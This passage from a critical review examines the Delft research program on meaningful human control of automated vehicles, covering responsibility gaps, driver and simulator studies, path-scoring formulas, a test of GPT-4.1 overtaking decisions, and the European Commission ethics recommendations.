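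Active responsibility can fail because a person is unaware of a duty, as the manager is of her duty to cyclists. It can also fail when a person knows the duty but does not act on it. The supervisor may know that a shuttle behaving oddly should stop, but lack the training to recognise odd behaviour or the courage to disrupt the timetable.

The manager's failure may also close the gap in culpability. If she should have known better, she is to blame for not asking about cyclists. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call the four gaps interconnected and argue that addressing one often requires attention to the others. In this case, however, a town could have a serious gap in active responsibility and none in culpability, because the manager's neglect of her duty gives the cyclist somebody to blame.

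### Explainable software and liable machines

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that making the shuttle's software easier to explain is neither sufficient nor always necessary to solve the problem. If investigators needed three months to work out why the shuttle turned, their explanation would help the cyclist understand the crash. It would not show that anyone could have predicted it, so the engineers and the supervisor would still have their excuses. But a manager who knowingly puts an unpredictable vehicle on public roads can fairly take the blame for that decision, even if nobody can explain the software. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci are less sure about developers, who have less say in such decisions.

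Lawyers and policy-makers have proposed compensating victims without proof of fault, or giving machines legal personhood. These schemes settle who pays the cyclist, but the council would still have no explanation and the manager would still think of cyclists as somebody else's concern. A rich company can also easily afford the occasional payment. Liability law requires provable harm, so it would not cover a shuttle that frightens cyclists every day without touching them.

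Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object to relying on these measures alone, but allow that some could form part of a wider plan. Santoni de Sio had himself suggested a compensation fund in his white paper. But their criticism underrates liability without fault. A company that must pay for every injury, even when it is not at fault, has a financial reason to prevent injuries. Legal personhood for machines would lose this advantage if it made the shuttle liable instead of the company.

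### Are the gaps real?

Friedman, in *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)*, distinguishes people who doubt that such gaps exist from people who accept them but see little reason to worry. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, partly hold both views. They compare autonomous weapons with child soldiers. A child may be too young to be fully responsible for a killing, but the commanders who armed the child are responsible for it. Simpson and Müller argue that a robot's partial autonomy likewise does not excuse the people who send it to war. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call this position "deflationism", but their own argument about the manager and the unpredictable vehicle is much the same.

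Simpson and Müller do accept a narrower gap in blame. Engineers build a bridge to a "tolerance level", the reliability it must have given the cost of more strength and the harm a collapse would do. If the bridge collapses in a once-in-300-years rainfall, people may die without anybody being to blame, because nobody had to build for such rain. Simpson and Müller set two conditions for killer robots. Civilians must face less risk than they would from an all-human army, and the risk must be as low as technology allows. By analogy, cyclists would have to be safer around the town's shuttle than around buses with drivers, and as safe as the technology could make them. If both conditions held, the broken leg might be nobody's fault, although the shuttle's owner might still owe compensation.

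Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some gaps in culpability are unavoidable and acceptable. The team's 2022 synthesis omits this concession and attributes to them the view that "all of these gaps must be avoided". They answer that the comparison with a bridge assumes what is in dispute. Engineers have long-established standards for bridges, but lawyers are still debating what counts as reasonable care for software that many companies shape and nobody can fully predict. This is a fair reply, but the problem it describes is a missing standard. If regulators and courts develop one, part of the gap should close without a new theory of control.

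They also object that the phrase "as low as technologically feasible" encourages engineers to decide alone what is safe enough. Courts used to rely largely on doctors' opinions to judge medical negligence, but have moved away from this because doctors can be too conservative or protect their own profession. This criticism of Simpson and Müller goes too far, since they treat the tolerance level as a moral and legal judgement and make public authorities responsible for regulation. A different problem with the phrase is that Simpson and Müller let cost limit how strong a bridge must be, but seem to let only technology limit how safe a killer robot must be. They don't say which standard would apply to something as ordinary as a shuttle.

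Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that technology creates a responsibility gap. He regards moral responsibility as a flexible practice that can accommodate new technologies. The synthesis mentions him among the doubters but does not answer him separately, though the division into four gaps offers an answer. Even if people can always find somebody to hold responsible, the transport officer still cannot explain the shuttle's settings and the manager still isn't asking about cyclists.

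Kiener (2025) argues that AI produces an abundance of responsibility, in which many people are responsible for the same harm. "Abundance" describes Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's treatment of the Uber crash better than "gap" does. They object that the legal case against the operator relied on a narrow notion of control. Uber had chosen to test unfinished software on public roads, and Arizona's authorities had allowed it because they wanted to attract technology companies. Both therefore seem to share the blame, and both owe the victim's relatives and the public an explanation. On this analysis, prosecutors charged only one of several culprits, which is unjust but doesn't mean that nobody was responsible.

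Others have since questioned the concept of a responsibility gap itself. Veluwenkamp, in *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025), calls it defective and proposes replacing it with two narrower concepts, "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments". Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility gaps and technology* (2025), argue that the problem comes from how people think about responsibility rather than from advanced technology.

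### Is the remedy too vague?

Even someone who accepts that all four gaps exist may doubt that "meaningful human control" is clear enough to close them. Kozlovski, citing Robbins and Davidovic, writes that the term has remained rather vague and contested in law. Scott Robbins made his case in an article announced by CASSIS, a research centre at the University of Bonn, in a notice titled *The many meanings of meaningful human control* (2023).

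Robbins finds several meanings in each word of "meaningful human control". "Human", for example, can refer to who has control or to a humanlike way of exercising it. He reads the tracking condition in the second sense, so that a machine could meet it by deciding on human moral reasons, with no person involved in the decision. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci had already addressed this reading in a 2021 footnote. They wrote that nobody has to program moral values into the machine, because the system includes people who can respond to moral reasons. Robbins is still right that tracking alone does not ensure that a person takes part in any particular decision, but the theory also requires tracing.

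Davidovic complains that people demand control without saying what it is for. It could serve safety, responsibility, human dignity, democratic consent or merely public trust, and each purpose calls for a different arrangement. A supervisor meant to prevent crashes needs only a few shuttles to watch and a brake that works immediately. A supervisor meant to answer for crashes needs good information and the authority to take a shuttle out of service, but perhaps no brake. The Delft team can reply that it gave the term definite conditions and named its purposes, safety and responsibility. This is a better reply to the charge of vagueness than to the demand for a purpose, because the team expects the same two conditions to serve both purposes, and its paper on city traffic adds freedom, dignity and democracy to them.

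### Automated cars among people on foot

In that paper, submitted in June 2021, Mecacci and colleagues asked how automated cars should share streets with human drivers, cyclists and pedestrians. Someone about to cross the road looks for signs that an approaching driver will slow down. An automated car may give different signs, or none, and may misread the pedestrian. Once people learn that such cars always brake, some will exploit this by stepping out wherever they like or holding up traffic for fun.

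The philosophers Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids had described three strategies for making automated and human-driven cars fit together. Mecacci and colleagues extended them to cyclists and pedestrians, and found a price attached to each:

- Cars could drive more like people. They might exceed the speed limit where everybody does, or edge forward to discourage someone from loitering on a crossing. This would make them easier to predict, but engineers would then be deciding which laws to break, although the laws came out of a democratic process. Faster driving also adds danger. And a person who crosses a solid line to avoid a collision can justify this to a judge, which a car may never be able to do.
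- People could behave more like the cars. Drivers would get speed limiters and alcohol locks, and pedestrians might wear devices that buzz when they take a risk. The cost is freedom and privacy. It would fall unfairly on pedestrians, who never chose to have automated cars on their streets.
- Drivers could take over whenever the traffic gets difficult. A person would then answer for the decision. But handovers are dangerous, manufacturers could shift the blame to drivers who had no fair chance to react, and passengers could not use the trip to work or rest.

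Mecacci and colleagues interpret these drawbacks as control that is missing or held by the wrong people. Cars that imitate people give engineers a power that belongs to lawmakers. Compulsory devices take decisions away from road users, and handovers give drivers control that they cannot exercise. This interpretation explains the objections about democracy and freedom well, but the privacy objection less well, because a device that records where people walk would intrude on them even if it left them free to choose where to go.

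Their alternative takes the form of a rule for a street with a zebra crossing. They place everyone involved on four levels:

1. pedestrians and other vulnerable road users;
2. drivers and passengers;
3. the designers of the vehicles;
4. the road authority, which stands for the law and society's values.

The system responds to the lowest level whose reasons fit those of all the levels above it. It ignores any higher level whose reasons do not fit those of the levels above that one.

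When a pedestrian steps onto the crossing, the car stops, because the pedestrian's wish to cross is consistent with the law and the car's design. A driver's wish to keep going conflicts with the law, so the car does not hand over the controls. If the pedestrian then stands in the road to annoy people, that conflicts with the law too, and the driver's reasons take priority. The driver can honk, take over and steer around the pedestrian, or let the car handle it. In any case, the car will not hit the pedestrian, because the top level forbids it.

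The driver has nothing to do on an ordinary trip, but the car is still under human control in the team's sense because it acts on the reasons of the pedestrian, the lawmaker and any driver who respects the law. Mecacci and colleagues hope this will keep the benefits of automation without giving software or engineers control of the street.

### Where the rule goes wrong

Pedestrians and drivers are about equally close to the car's behaviour on the scale of reasons, and Mecacci and colleagues put pedestrians on the lowest level to favour them, but the rule puts pedestrians at a disadvantage. Suppose a pedestrian wants to cross where the law gives neither side priority, and a law-abiding driver wants to drive on. The pedestrian's wish conflicts with a legitimate reason one level up, so the car follows the driver. If the levels were swapped, the pedestrian would go first. The outcomes at the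 zebra crossing would stay the same, because there the law settles who is in the right.

The authors also suggest that drivers could have some freedom to speed where this endangers little else. This conflicts with their own rule, which places the speed limit at the top level, where it overrides a driver who wants to exceed it. The suggestion also repeats what they criticised in cars that imitate people, unless lawmakers raise the limit so that these drivers are no longer speeding.

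The tracing condition causes more trouble, because Mecacci and colleagues require designers to ensure that the system never responds to people who lack the necessary ability, knowledge and awareness of their role. A six-year-old at the crossing lacks all three, so if the requirement is taken literally, the car should ignore the child's wish to cross. It would still stop, because the law protects the child, but the child would no longer be one of the system's controllers. The synthesis has a more sensible version of the theory, which leaves open whether the people whose reasons a system tracks are the same people who meet the tracing condition.

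Mecacci and colleagues also propose educating pedestrians and cyclists to deal with automated traffic, which they accept as a drawback of spreading control more widely. They thought it unfair to burden these road users with a buzzing device, and education is a milder form of the same burden.

They acknowledge that the system has to notice when somebody stops respecting other people's reasons, which is difficult because a pedestrian who stands still on a crossing may be making mischief or looking for a dropped key. They leave this problem to future research and expect well-designed streets to help, for instance through physical barriers. Letting passengers take over also raises a problem they had already identified with partial automation, because a passenger who has been reading for twenty minutes is poorly prepared to steer around someone. It would be safer to let passengers choose among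 manoeuvres that the car carries out itself.

### Pods and the limits of the program

The program planned to use a shuttle like the one in the invented crash as one of its three cases. Santoni de Sio and colleagues mention pods in the introduction to their synthesis. They expect pods under a supervisor, possibly a remote one, to be one of the two main steps towards automation in the next 10 to 15 years, along with partial automation such as dual-mode cars. But they report no results on pods, and they list remotely supervised level 4 vehicles among the applications for future research. They say only that a remote operator might relieve drivers of tasks they have not been taught, but might also face new and increasingly complex ones.

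The team's synthesis therefore did not test Santoni de Sio's early confidence in calm, well-trained control rooms. A test would need to show how many shuttles one person can watch and how long that person needs to understand what one of them is doing. The platoon research gives reason for caution, because drivers in the following vehicles also had little to do and a poor view of the road.

Santoni de Sio and colleagues acknowledge other limits, including their reliance on desk research and simulations. This matters a great deal for the zebra crossing proposal, which depends on whether a car can detect people's intentions, but little for the division into four gaps, which is a matter of definition.

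They also considered only two values, safety and human responsibility, and not others such as security, fairness or privacy. This omission matters when judging, for example, a camera that tracks the supervisor's eyes. The camera could prevent crashes and help establish who was paying attention, which would serve both values, but the main objection to it is privacy.

Their list of future research also includes how better ways of assigning responsibility relate to road safety. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci had argued that people who can escape blame have less reason to take care. That is plausible, but people who fear blame may also hide their mistakes, and the program did not measure which effect is larger.

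The team did not specifically study how institutions would use the framework. It assumed European approval procedures and legal conditions, though it expected the framework to work elsewhere. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci want public officials, rather than IT experts and private companies, to be able to explain what their institutions do. Whether the town's transport officer can do so depends on the contract with the supplier, the officer's staff and what the council has the power to demand.

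## Measuring the two conditions in drivers and driving software (2021–2026)

The program had planned to test how drivers take back control, but the pandemic reduced its experiment to two rehearsals with one participant each. Researchers at Delft have since collected evidence from larger groups of drivers and from driving software. Much of it comes from Lucas Suryana's doctoral project, supervised by Simeon Calvert and Bart van Arem of the original team and by Arkady Zgonnikov. People who favour the theory therefore did most of the testing.

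### Four properties for designers

To measure tracking and tracing, researchers first needed to know what to look for in a particular system. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, proposed four properties that designers could act on:

1. The system has an explicit "moral operational design domain". An ordinary operational design domain describes where a car can drive, and this one adds what the car ought to do there. A hammer can serve as a weapon, for example, but ought not to.
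2. People and software have compatible pictures of the task and of each other's limits. This fails if a driver thinks the car is steering while the car is leaving the steering to the driver.
3. Nobody has more responsibility than authority, or more authority than ability. A car that alerts its driver at the last second leaves the driver with authority but no ability to use it.
4. People's decisions are linked to what the system does. The "forward link" requires people to know, when they make a morally important decision about the system, that they are responsible for it. The "backward link" requires that anyone looking into an outcome can readily find the human decisions behind it.

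The first property supports both tracking and tracing. The second mainly helps the system track people's reasons, and the third allows people to act on their responsibility. The fourth makes tracing open to inspection, and Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues acknowledge that it may be stricter than the original condition. It requires organisations to keep records of relevant design, use and policy decisions, whereas Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven required only a person with the right understanding.

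The thirteen researchers, including van den Hoven, arrived at these properties by brainstorming. They did not test the properties or set thresholds for them. In 2025, Calvert wrote that the concept still did not give explicit enough guidelines for practice. But later researchers could still ask drivers about the properties.

### Tesla drivers who felt safe anyway

The first driver study, *User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems* (Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues, 2024), reused interviews from Sina Nordhoff's earlier research. It analysed the 99 usable interviews, out of 103, with people who drove Teslas with the "Full Self-Driving" Beta software. Despite its name, this is a level 2 system that the driver must supervise.

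A program searched the transcripts for words about driving tasks, such as "brake", that occurred close to words about safety or trust. The researchers then read each passage and judged whether the car had done what the driver expected. If it had, they counted the driver's reason as tracked. The totals for accelerating, braking, changing lanes and keeping to a lane are:

| What the driver felt | Reason tracked | Reason not tracked |
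|---|---|---|
| Safe | 41 | 13 |
| Unsafe | 0 | 37 |
| Trust | 22 | 2 |
| Lack of trust | 1 | 9 |

No driver described feeling unsafe when the car did what they expected. But in 13 of the 50 passages about safety in which the car did something unexpected, the driver still felt safe. Some of these drivers felt safe because they were ready to correct the car. One kept a foot on the accelerator almost all the time, to override the car if it braked suddenly. Another braked manually whenever the car approached a stop sign too fast, and had never felt unsafe. These drivers' sense of safety is therefore poor evidence that the car was tracking their reasons.

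Other passages show a problem with the coding. One driver was impressed that the car would move into a lane that did not look faster but was ten seconds later. Suryana and colleagues count this as a failure to track, because the driver had not expected the move. However, the move served the driver's plan to arrive soon, which is a more distal reason on the scale of reasons. The coding missed this because the study covered only tactical and operational reasons.

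The zero in the table may also be partly due to the method. The researchers identified both the driver's feeling and the car's behaviour from the same interview passage, and a driver who felt unsafe was likely to describe what the car did as wrong. Recordings from the cars would have provided an independent check, and Suryana and colleagues recommend using them in future. They also note that their search words may have missed drivers who made the same points in different words. The interviewees, recruited through social media, had all joined a test program for new software and may have been unusually tolerant of its mistakes.

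### Two ways to share a steering wheel

*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* reports an experiment that recorded both what drivers did and what they felt. Twenty-four people aged 23 to 36, from the student and research community at Delft, used a driving simulator with a virtual-reality headset and a force-feedback steering wheel. The car drove at a fixed 50 km/h along a two-way country road. Participants had no pedals and had to overtake slower traffic by steering into the opposite lane and back.

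After practising, each participant drove once by hand and eight times with automation, four in each of two modes. In haptic shared control, the driver and the automation turned the wheel at the same time, and each could sense the other's force. In traded control, only one of them steered at a time. The automation gave control to the driver when the driver pushed hard enough, and gradually took over again after the driver had eased off for more than a second.

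In every automated run, the car steered towards a motorcyclist without warning, as if it had not detected the rider, and the participants had to prevent the collision. After each run they rated seven statements from 1 to 10, such as "I felt that I had sufficient control over the automated vehicle". Five statements covered the second, third and fourth properties, and the other two covered safety and trust.

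| Measure | Shared control compared with traded control |
|---|---|
| Reaction time after the car's error | Shorter |
| Strongest force on the wheel | Lower |
| Shortest time to a collision | Longer |
| Number of takeovers | Higher |
| Felt control, understanding of the car, working together | Higher |
| Felt safety and trust | Higher |
| Feeling that the car understood the driver | No clear difference |
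| Feeling responsible | No clear difference |

Shared control therefore felt more meaningful on most questions, although the researchers made no predictions about these ratings and treat the differences as exploratory. In written answers, participants said they liked being able to reach the wheel at all times, override the car easily and feel gentle forces that matched their intentions. They disliked abrupt changes of control and a wheel that pushed against them.

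The differences in reaction time and takeovers are harder to interpret because the researchers defined both measures differently in the two modes. In shared control, a reaction began as soon as the driver and car pushed in opposite directions. In traded control, it began when the driver took authority from the car. Reactions in shared control may appear faster partly because they were defined to start earlier. The longer time to a collision also favours shared control and does not have this problem.

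The researchers had also made 15 predictions about which measurements would correlate with which feelings, and only one held. The more the driver and the car pushed against each other, the less the driver felt understood. The evidence for this is fairly strong (p = 0.001) and would remain significant after a standard correction for 15 tests.

The car in this experiment, however, followed a recorded path and did not adapt to the driver. The researchers infer that careful tuning of the steering may be enough to make drivers feel understood. Such tuning is useful for comfort but makes tracking harder to measure, because a manufacturer could raise the score by softening the steering without making the car more responsive to people's plans.

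Low conflict between car and driver is not always a good sign. A car that resists a drowsy driver drifting off the road does so because it is tracking the driver's plan to get home. In the experiment, the driver was right whenever the car made its planned error, which made it easier to equate low conflict with good tracking. The researchers want future experiments to include situations where the automation does better than the driver.

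Participants who reacted later to the car's error felt more in control, which also went against the prediction. The researchers considered whether a strong feeling of control had made people complacent, but this does not fit the finding that shared control produced both quicker reactions and a stronger feeling of control. They suggest instead that a late reaction requires a bigger correction, which feels more like being in charge. The result (p = 0.014) would not be statistically significant after correction for 15 tests.

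Participants rated their responsibility highly in both modes. The researchers had told them beforehand that they had to intervene when the car behaved unsafely, and this was apparently enough for them to accept the role. The rating covers only the forward link, since it records whether drivers felt responsible, not whether anyone could trace a crash back to the right person. It also does not show that drivers could do what they felt responsible for.

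The researchers acknowledge that the experiment's participants were few, young and highly educated. The schedule is a more serious limitation for studying the program's main worry about drivers, because the car made eight dangerous errors in about 14 minutes, which gave participants good reason to stay alert. The experiment therefore cannot establish whether shared control would keep a driver attentive on a long, uneventful trip.

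### Scoring a path for three people

Software can in principle take account of people who are not in the car. Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons*, proposed a way to score each path a car could take against the reasons of everyone concerned. Unlike the program's 2020 overtaking model, it gives the cyclist a separate score. The calculation has five steps:

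1. List the relevant people and their reasons.
2. For each moment of the path, score from 0 to 1 how well the car satisfies each reason.
3. Average these scores over the whole path.
4. Combine each person's reasons into one score, then combine the people's scores using weights that add up to 1.
5. Multiply the result by a balance factor, which is 1 when everyone has equal weight and 0 when anyone has none.

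Their example is a car behind a cyclist who is riding at 5 km/h on a road with a double solid line, with no oncoming traffic. A policymaker wants the car to stay in its lane, the driver wants to get past, and the cyclist wants space and does not want a car behind for long. At each moment they score the car as follows, with distances in metres and times in seconds:

Policymaker = 1 in the car's own lane, otherwise e^(−0.2 × distance over the line)

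Driver = 1 until the driver's patience runs out, then e^(−0.2 × time since then)

Cyclist = e^(−0.2 × distance by which the car is too close) × e^(−0.2 × time the car has followed for too long)

Each part of the cyclist's score is 1 while the car keeps its distance or has not followed for too long. The driver's score also returns to 1 once the car is far enough from the cyclist.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the driver and the cyclist have both just run out of patience, and the car can take one of two paths over the next ten seconds. On the first, it stays behind the cyclist at exactly the cyclist's minimum distance. On the second, it spends four seconds one metre over the line and one metre too close to the cyclist, then drives on in its own lane, well clear.

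| | Stay behind | Overtake |
|---|---|---|
| Policymaker | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Driver | 0.43 | 0.88 |
| Cyclist | 0.43 | 0.83 |
| Total with equal weights | 0.62 | 0.88 |

Suryana and colleagues compared staying behind with overtaking at a small, medium or large gap. With equal weights, overtaking at a small gap scored highest and staying behind scored lowest. They stress that no path is best under all weights, and they do not conclude that cars should break the law.

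The result depends heavily on the number 0.2, which appears in every formula. It makes one metre over a solid line as bad for the policymaker as one second of impatience is for the driver. A car in the middle of the oncoming lane, 1.75 metres over the line, still scores 0.70 with the policymaker. In the invented example, staying behind would score best only if the policymaker's score carried more than about 85 per cent of the weight. Suryana and colleagues acknowledge that some people, such as the police, may see a rule as either obeyed or broken.

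The cyclist's formula is too lenient as well. If the minimum distance is two metres, a car that touches the cyclist still scores 0.67 for space at that moment, and averaging over the path reduces the penalty further. The planning software that proposes the paths must therefore rule out collisions before the paths are scored.

The balance factor is meant to stop designers from ignoring anyone:

Balance = (1 − D / L) × M

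D is the root-mean-square difference between the actual weights and equal weights, L is the square root of the sum of the squared equal weights, and M is the lowest actual weight divided by an equal weight. For weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, the factor is about 0.40, although the paper prints 0.487. A designer can use it to spot lopsided weights. But because it depends only on the weights, it multiplies every path's score by the same number, so it cannot change which path is selected or improve how the car treats the cyclist.

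Suryana and colleagues suggest that approval authorities could use the scores to examine a car's decisions without seeing the manufacturer's code. The separate scores would help because they show whose reasons were outweighed. The total is less informative because it measures how well a path fits the designers' formulas. Those formulas draw on research into drivers' impatience and cyclists' discomfort, but in this study the researchers did not ask drivers, cyclists or policymakers whether the scores matched their reasons.

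### Changing the reasons given to a language model

Scoring paths requires software that evaluates several paths and lets engineers inspect them. Some newer driving software instead uses a vision-language model, which takes in images and text and replies in text, including explanations of its decisions. The model may reach a decision for other reasons and produce the explanation afterwards. Suryana, Bierenga and colleagues tested in *CARE-Drive* (2026) whether such a model's decisions change when people give it their reasons.

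This is closer to the original tracking condition, which is about what the system would do if people's reasons were different. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues compare tracking to a thermometer, whose mercury should move with the temperature and stay still when only the humidity changes. A test of tracking therefore has to check that the system responds to the right things and ignores the rest.

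The researchers used three versions of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 instead of the newer GPT-5.2 because of limits on access and cost. Each model received a picture from the driver's seat and a description of a car that had followed a cyclist for 24 seconds on a road with a double solid line. The model had to choose between overtaking and staying behind. In an earlier study, most of the automated-driving experts had recommended overtaking on the empty road, even though it was illegal.

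Without a list of reasons, none of the models overtook in any run. The researchers then added 13 kinds of reasons from the expert interviews, including safety, obeying rules, efficiency, comfort and fairness. The instructions put avoiding physical harm first and told the model to weigh the other reasons against each other. These are the numbers of runs, out of 30, in which each model overtook once it had the list:

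| Instructions, with the list of reasons | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4.1 nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just decide | 20 | 15 | 0 |
| Reason step by step | 30 | 28 | 8 |
| Compare the two options | 30 | 25 | 11 |

The list clearly affected the decision, but the reason is less certain. The models received all 13 reasons or none, so the test cannot separate the effect of efficiency, say, from that of comfort. The list also presented obeying the rules as one consideration among many, and a single sentence allowing the car to cross the line when it was safe might have had the same effect. The researchers could have tried that sentence, or a list with a different order of priority, to see whether the decision changed accordingly.

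The paper's abstract describes a test of causal influence, but its discussion states that it makes no causal claim. The experiment does show that adding the list caused the larger models to overtake more often, because only the instructions changed. It cannot establish whether the models used the reasons in the way their explanations suggest.

For the next stage, the researchers chose the full GPT-4.1 and instructed it to compare the two options. They added an oncoming car to the scene and varied the traffic, how hurried the passenger was and how long the explanation could be. They ran each of the 120 combinations 30 times, then fitted a statistical model to the 3,600 decisions. Its baseline case has an oncoming car 1.7 seconds away, no car behind, a passenger who is not in a hurry, 12 seconds spent behind the cyclist and no limit on the explanation.

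| Change from the starting case | Estimated chance of overtaking |
|---|---|
| None | 12.4% |
| Oncoming car 8.5 seconds away | 74.3% |
| Another car waiting behind | 34.9% |
| Passenger in a hurry | 5.6% |
| 24 seconds spent behind the cyclist | 11.9% (no significant effect) |
| Explanation limited to a few sentences | 0.2% |

The model responded sensibly to the distance of the oncoming car. It did not respond to the time spent behind the cyclist, which the researchers had included to represent delay and discomfort. It became more cautious when a passenger was in a hurry, which surprised them. This may be better than the response they expected, since a passenger's hurry does not justify pulling out in front of an oncoming car.

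The last row most weakens the claim that the model tracks reasons. Limiting the length of the explanation has no bearing on whether overtaking is safe, legal or considerate, yet it cut the odds of overtaking by a factor of about 66. Moving the oncoming car from 1.7 to 8.5 seconds away, which makes overtaking safer, raised the odds by a smaller factor of 20.

In an earlier round of tests, with no limit on the length of explanations, the chosen set-up overtook in 77 per cent of runs on an empty road and in 93 per cent with an oncoming car 8.5 seconds away. An oncoming car is not a reason to overtake more often. Suryana and colleagues treat the 93 per cent as strong agreement with the experts and chose these instructions partly because of it, but the experts had recommended overtaking on an empty road. The long answers also took about 20 seconds to produce, which is far too long when an oncoming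 car is 8.5 seconds away.

With short explanations, the same model overtook in 97 per cent of runs on the empty road and never when a car was coming. Its answers took about five seconds. This version seems safer, and the researchers used it when they let the model make decisions in a driving simulator. Their statistical analysis covers only scenes with an oncoming car, so the short answers appear unresponsive when they may reflect caution.

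Before the model received the list, it always obeyed the law, as the lawmaker wanted. Afterwards, it often did what most of the experts wanted. Whether that is an improvement depends on whose reasons should prevail, which cannot be determined by counting overtaking decisions. Even perfect agreement with the experts would therefore not show that the model responds to the right reasons.

### Tracing has had less attention

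The path scores, CARE-Drive and the 2024 Tesla study deal only with tracking. The simulator experiment included one question about responsibility. Most attempts to measure tracing came from elsewhere, notably Verhagen and colleagues' work on firefighting robots, which left out tracking.

Suryana's 2026 dissertation includes a second analysis of the Tesla interviews that covers both conditions and concludes that Tesla's systems do not fully meet either. Suryana admits this was predictable, because Tesla assigns all formal responsibility to the driver while keeping the car's decision logic opaque. The analysis also found that drivers knew they were responsible for supervising the car, but some became complacent as they came to trust it. They met the tracing condition as worded, because they understood their role, but failed the stricter version, which also requires people to be able and motivated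 to prevent harm.

This creates a conflict between the two conditions. In the simulator experiment, some participants said that dangerous moments made them feel more responsible and monotonous driving made them feel less responsible. One proposition Suryana defended with the dissertation is that operators will keep feeling responsible only if they continuously perceive the situation as potentially hazardous. If so, a level 2 car that tracks its driver's reasons well will gradually weaken the driver's sense of responsibility. The proposition goes beyond the evidence, because every automated run in the simulator included a dangerous error. The researchers therefore could not find out whether shared control, which seemed to keep drivers more engaged, would also keep them feeling responsible when nothing went wrong. The proposition does fit what the driving examiners had told the program about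 monitoring.

Suryana concludes that recordings of behaviour can capture some aspects of tracking in particular events, but that researchers cannot infer tracing from behaviour alone. The conclusion about tracing is convincing, because two drivers may brake at the same moment although only one knows what the car can do. The conclusion about tracking rests on thin evidence, mainly the link between conflict at the wheel and drivers' feeling that the car understood them, and that car did not adapt to anyone. Another of Suryana's propositions is that nobody will ever hear the statement "This system is fully under meaningful human control".

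These studies also looked for tracing only in drivers. Under the theory, an engineer or manager who understands the car and accepts responsibility for it would satisfy the tracing condition, but none of the studies measured whether carmakers employ such a person. None tested the backward link either. Researchers could test it by giving investigators the records of a simulated crash and timing how long they take to find out who chose the settings that led to it.

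## Advice to regulators and its effect (2020–2026)

Governments could require carmakers to keep records that link a crash to the people who made the relevant decisions. The Delft team had promised policy-makers material for regulation, and in 2022 Santoni de Sio and colleagues wrote that their work had become "a powerful and effective channel of communication". They said it had let people outside the university translate the findings into their own fields. Their examples were a European Commission expert group, the United Nations body that harmonises vehicle rules, and the Dutch law on experiments with self-driving vehicles.

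This claim means only that people working on these subjects could use the findings, not that anybody changed a rule because of them. The evidence is good for the expert group, thin for the UN and poor for the Dutch law.

### The European expert group

The expert group began work in June 2019 and had 14 members from ethics, law, philosophy and vehicle research. They met six times in a year and discussed a draft with researchers, policy-makers and people from industry at one of those meetings. The Commission published their report on 18 September 2020, according to Connected Automated Driving's *New recommendations for a safe and ethical transition towards driverless mobility published* (2020). Santoni de Sio was a member and the group's rapporteur, as he notes in *The European Commission report on ethics of connected and automated vehicles* (2021).

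*Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues, 2020) contains 20 recommendations. The last five concern responsibility, and four of those have close counterparts in the Delft work.

| Recommendation | Kind of responsibility | What the group wants | Closest idea from Delft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | Obligation | A shared map of who has to do what | Active responsibility |
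| 17 | Virtue | People who are able and motivated to do their duty, with driver training and licensing to match | Active responsibility |
| 18 | Accountability | People who can explain what a vehicle did, and places where others can question them | Moral and public accountability |
| 19 | Culpability | Fair blame, without impunity or scapegoats | Culpability and the tracing condition |
| 20 | Legal liability | Fair compensation for victims | None of the four gaps |

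Recommendation 19 most clearly matches the Delft program's wording. Bonnefon and colleagues want each company, organisation, network and technology to have "at least one human person (ideally more)" along the chain from design to use who has enough power, knowledge and expertise, and who is aware that others may react morally or legally if something goes wrong. This is the tracing condition with a few additions, and an endnote cites Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's 2018 paper.

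The additions make the condition stricter. The 2018 paper required one suitable person somewhere in the design or use of the whole system, so a single engineer at the carmaker might have been enough. Under Recommendation 19, the software supplier and the operator of the traffic network would each need such a person too. An engineer who understands a dangerous setting but has no authority to change it could meet the original wording but not the group's, which also requires power. The recommendation also keeps knowledge and moral awareness in the same person, unlike the evaluation cascade.

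Recommendation 18 applies a similar idea to explanation. Carmakers should train at least some of their developers to be technically competent and aware that others may ask them to account for the system's behaviour. The group wants people to be able to explain what a car did by referring to the choices of at least one person, and for this it cites the paper in which Mecacci and Santoni de Sio introduced the scale of reasons. It doesn't expect anyone to trace every movement of the car to one person's action.

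Other parts of the report repeat conclusions from the team's work on crashes and drivers. Bonnefon and colleagues call it scapegoating to blame a user for a crash that followed a split-second handover. They say companies and governments should not deploy technology that does not fit the abilities of the people available. They cite a simulator study by other researchers in which nobody kept the car on the road when it failed two seconds before a curve. In another study, professional truck drivers in a platoon responded well to timely requests in non-critical situations. The group concludes designers should always avoid sudden handovers.

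Tracking had less visible influence on the recommendations. The phrase "meaningful human control" does not appear in them, and none requires a vehicle to respond to the relevant people's reasons in general. Recommendation 4 comes closest, because it covers cases where obeying a traffic rule would defeat the rule's purpose. Regulators could change the rule, have the car hand the decision to a human, or let the car break the rule if it can produce an explanation that a court can judge afterwards. The human could be a worker in a remote centre who authorises the manoeuvre, if they have enough time and information.

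The group rejects comfort and efficiency as justifications for breaking a traffic rule, a limit that later Delft research does not set. In Suryana and colleagues' path scores, for example, a driver's impatience counts in favour of crossing a double solid line. Under Recommendation 4, a car could still leave its lane to avoid a collision or to let an ambulance through, but not to spare its passenger a long wait behind a cyclist.

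The program's ideas clearly reached this report, which cites five of the team's papers on control and responsibility, including one still awaiting publication, and lists Santoni de Sio's 2016 white paper among seven key documents. However, the rapporteur had helped to develop the ideas that the report adopts, so it is weaker evidence of persuasion than if a group without him had adopted them, although 13 other experts also put their names to the text. The report is not binding. The Commission states that the report reflects only the authors' views, and according to the report, some recommendations "may be used to develop new regulations".

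### The Dutch law and the United Nations

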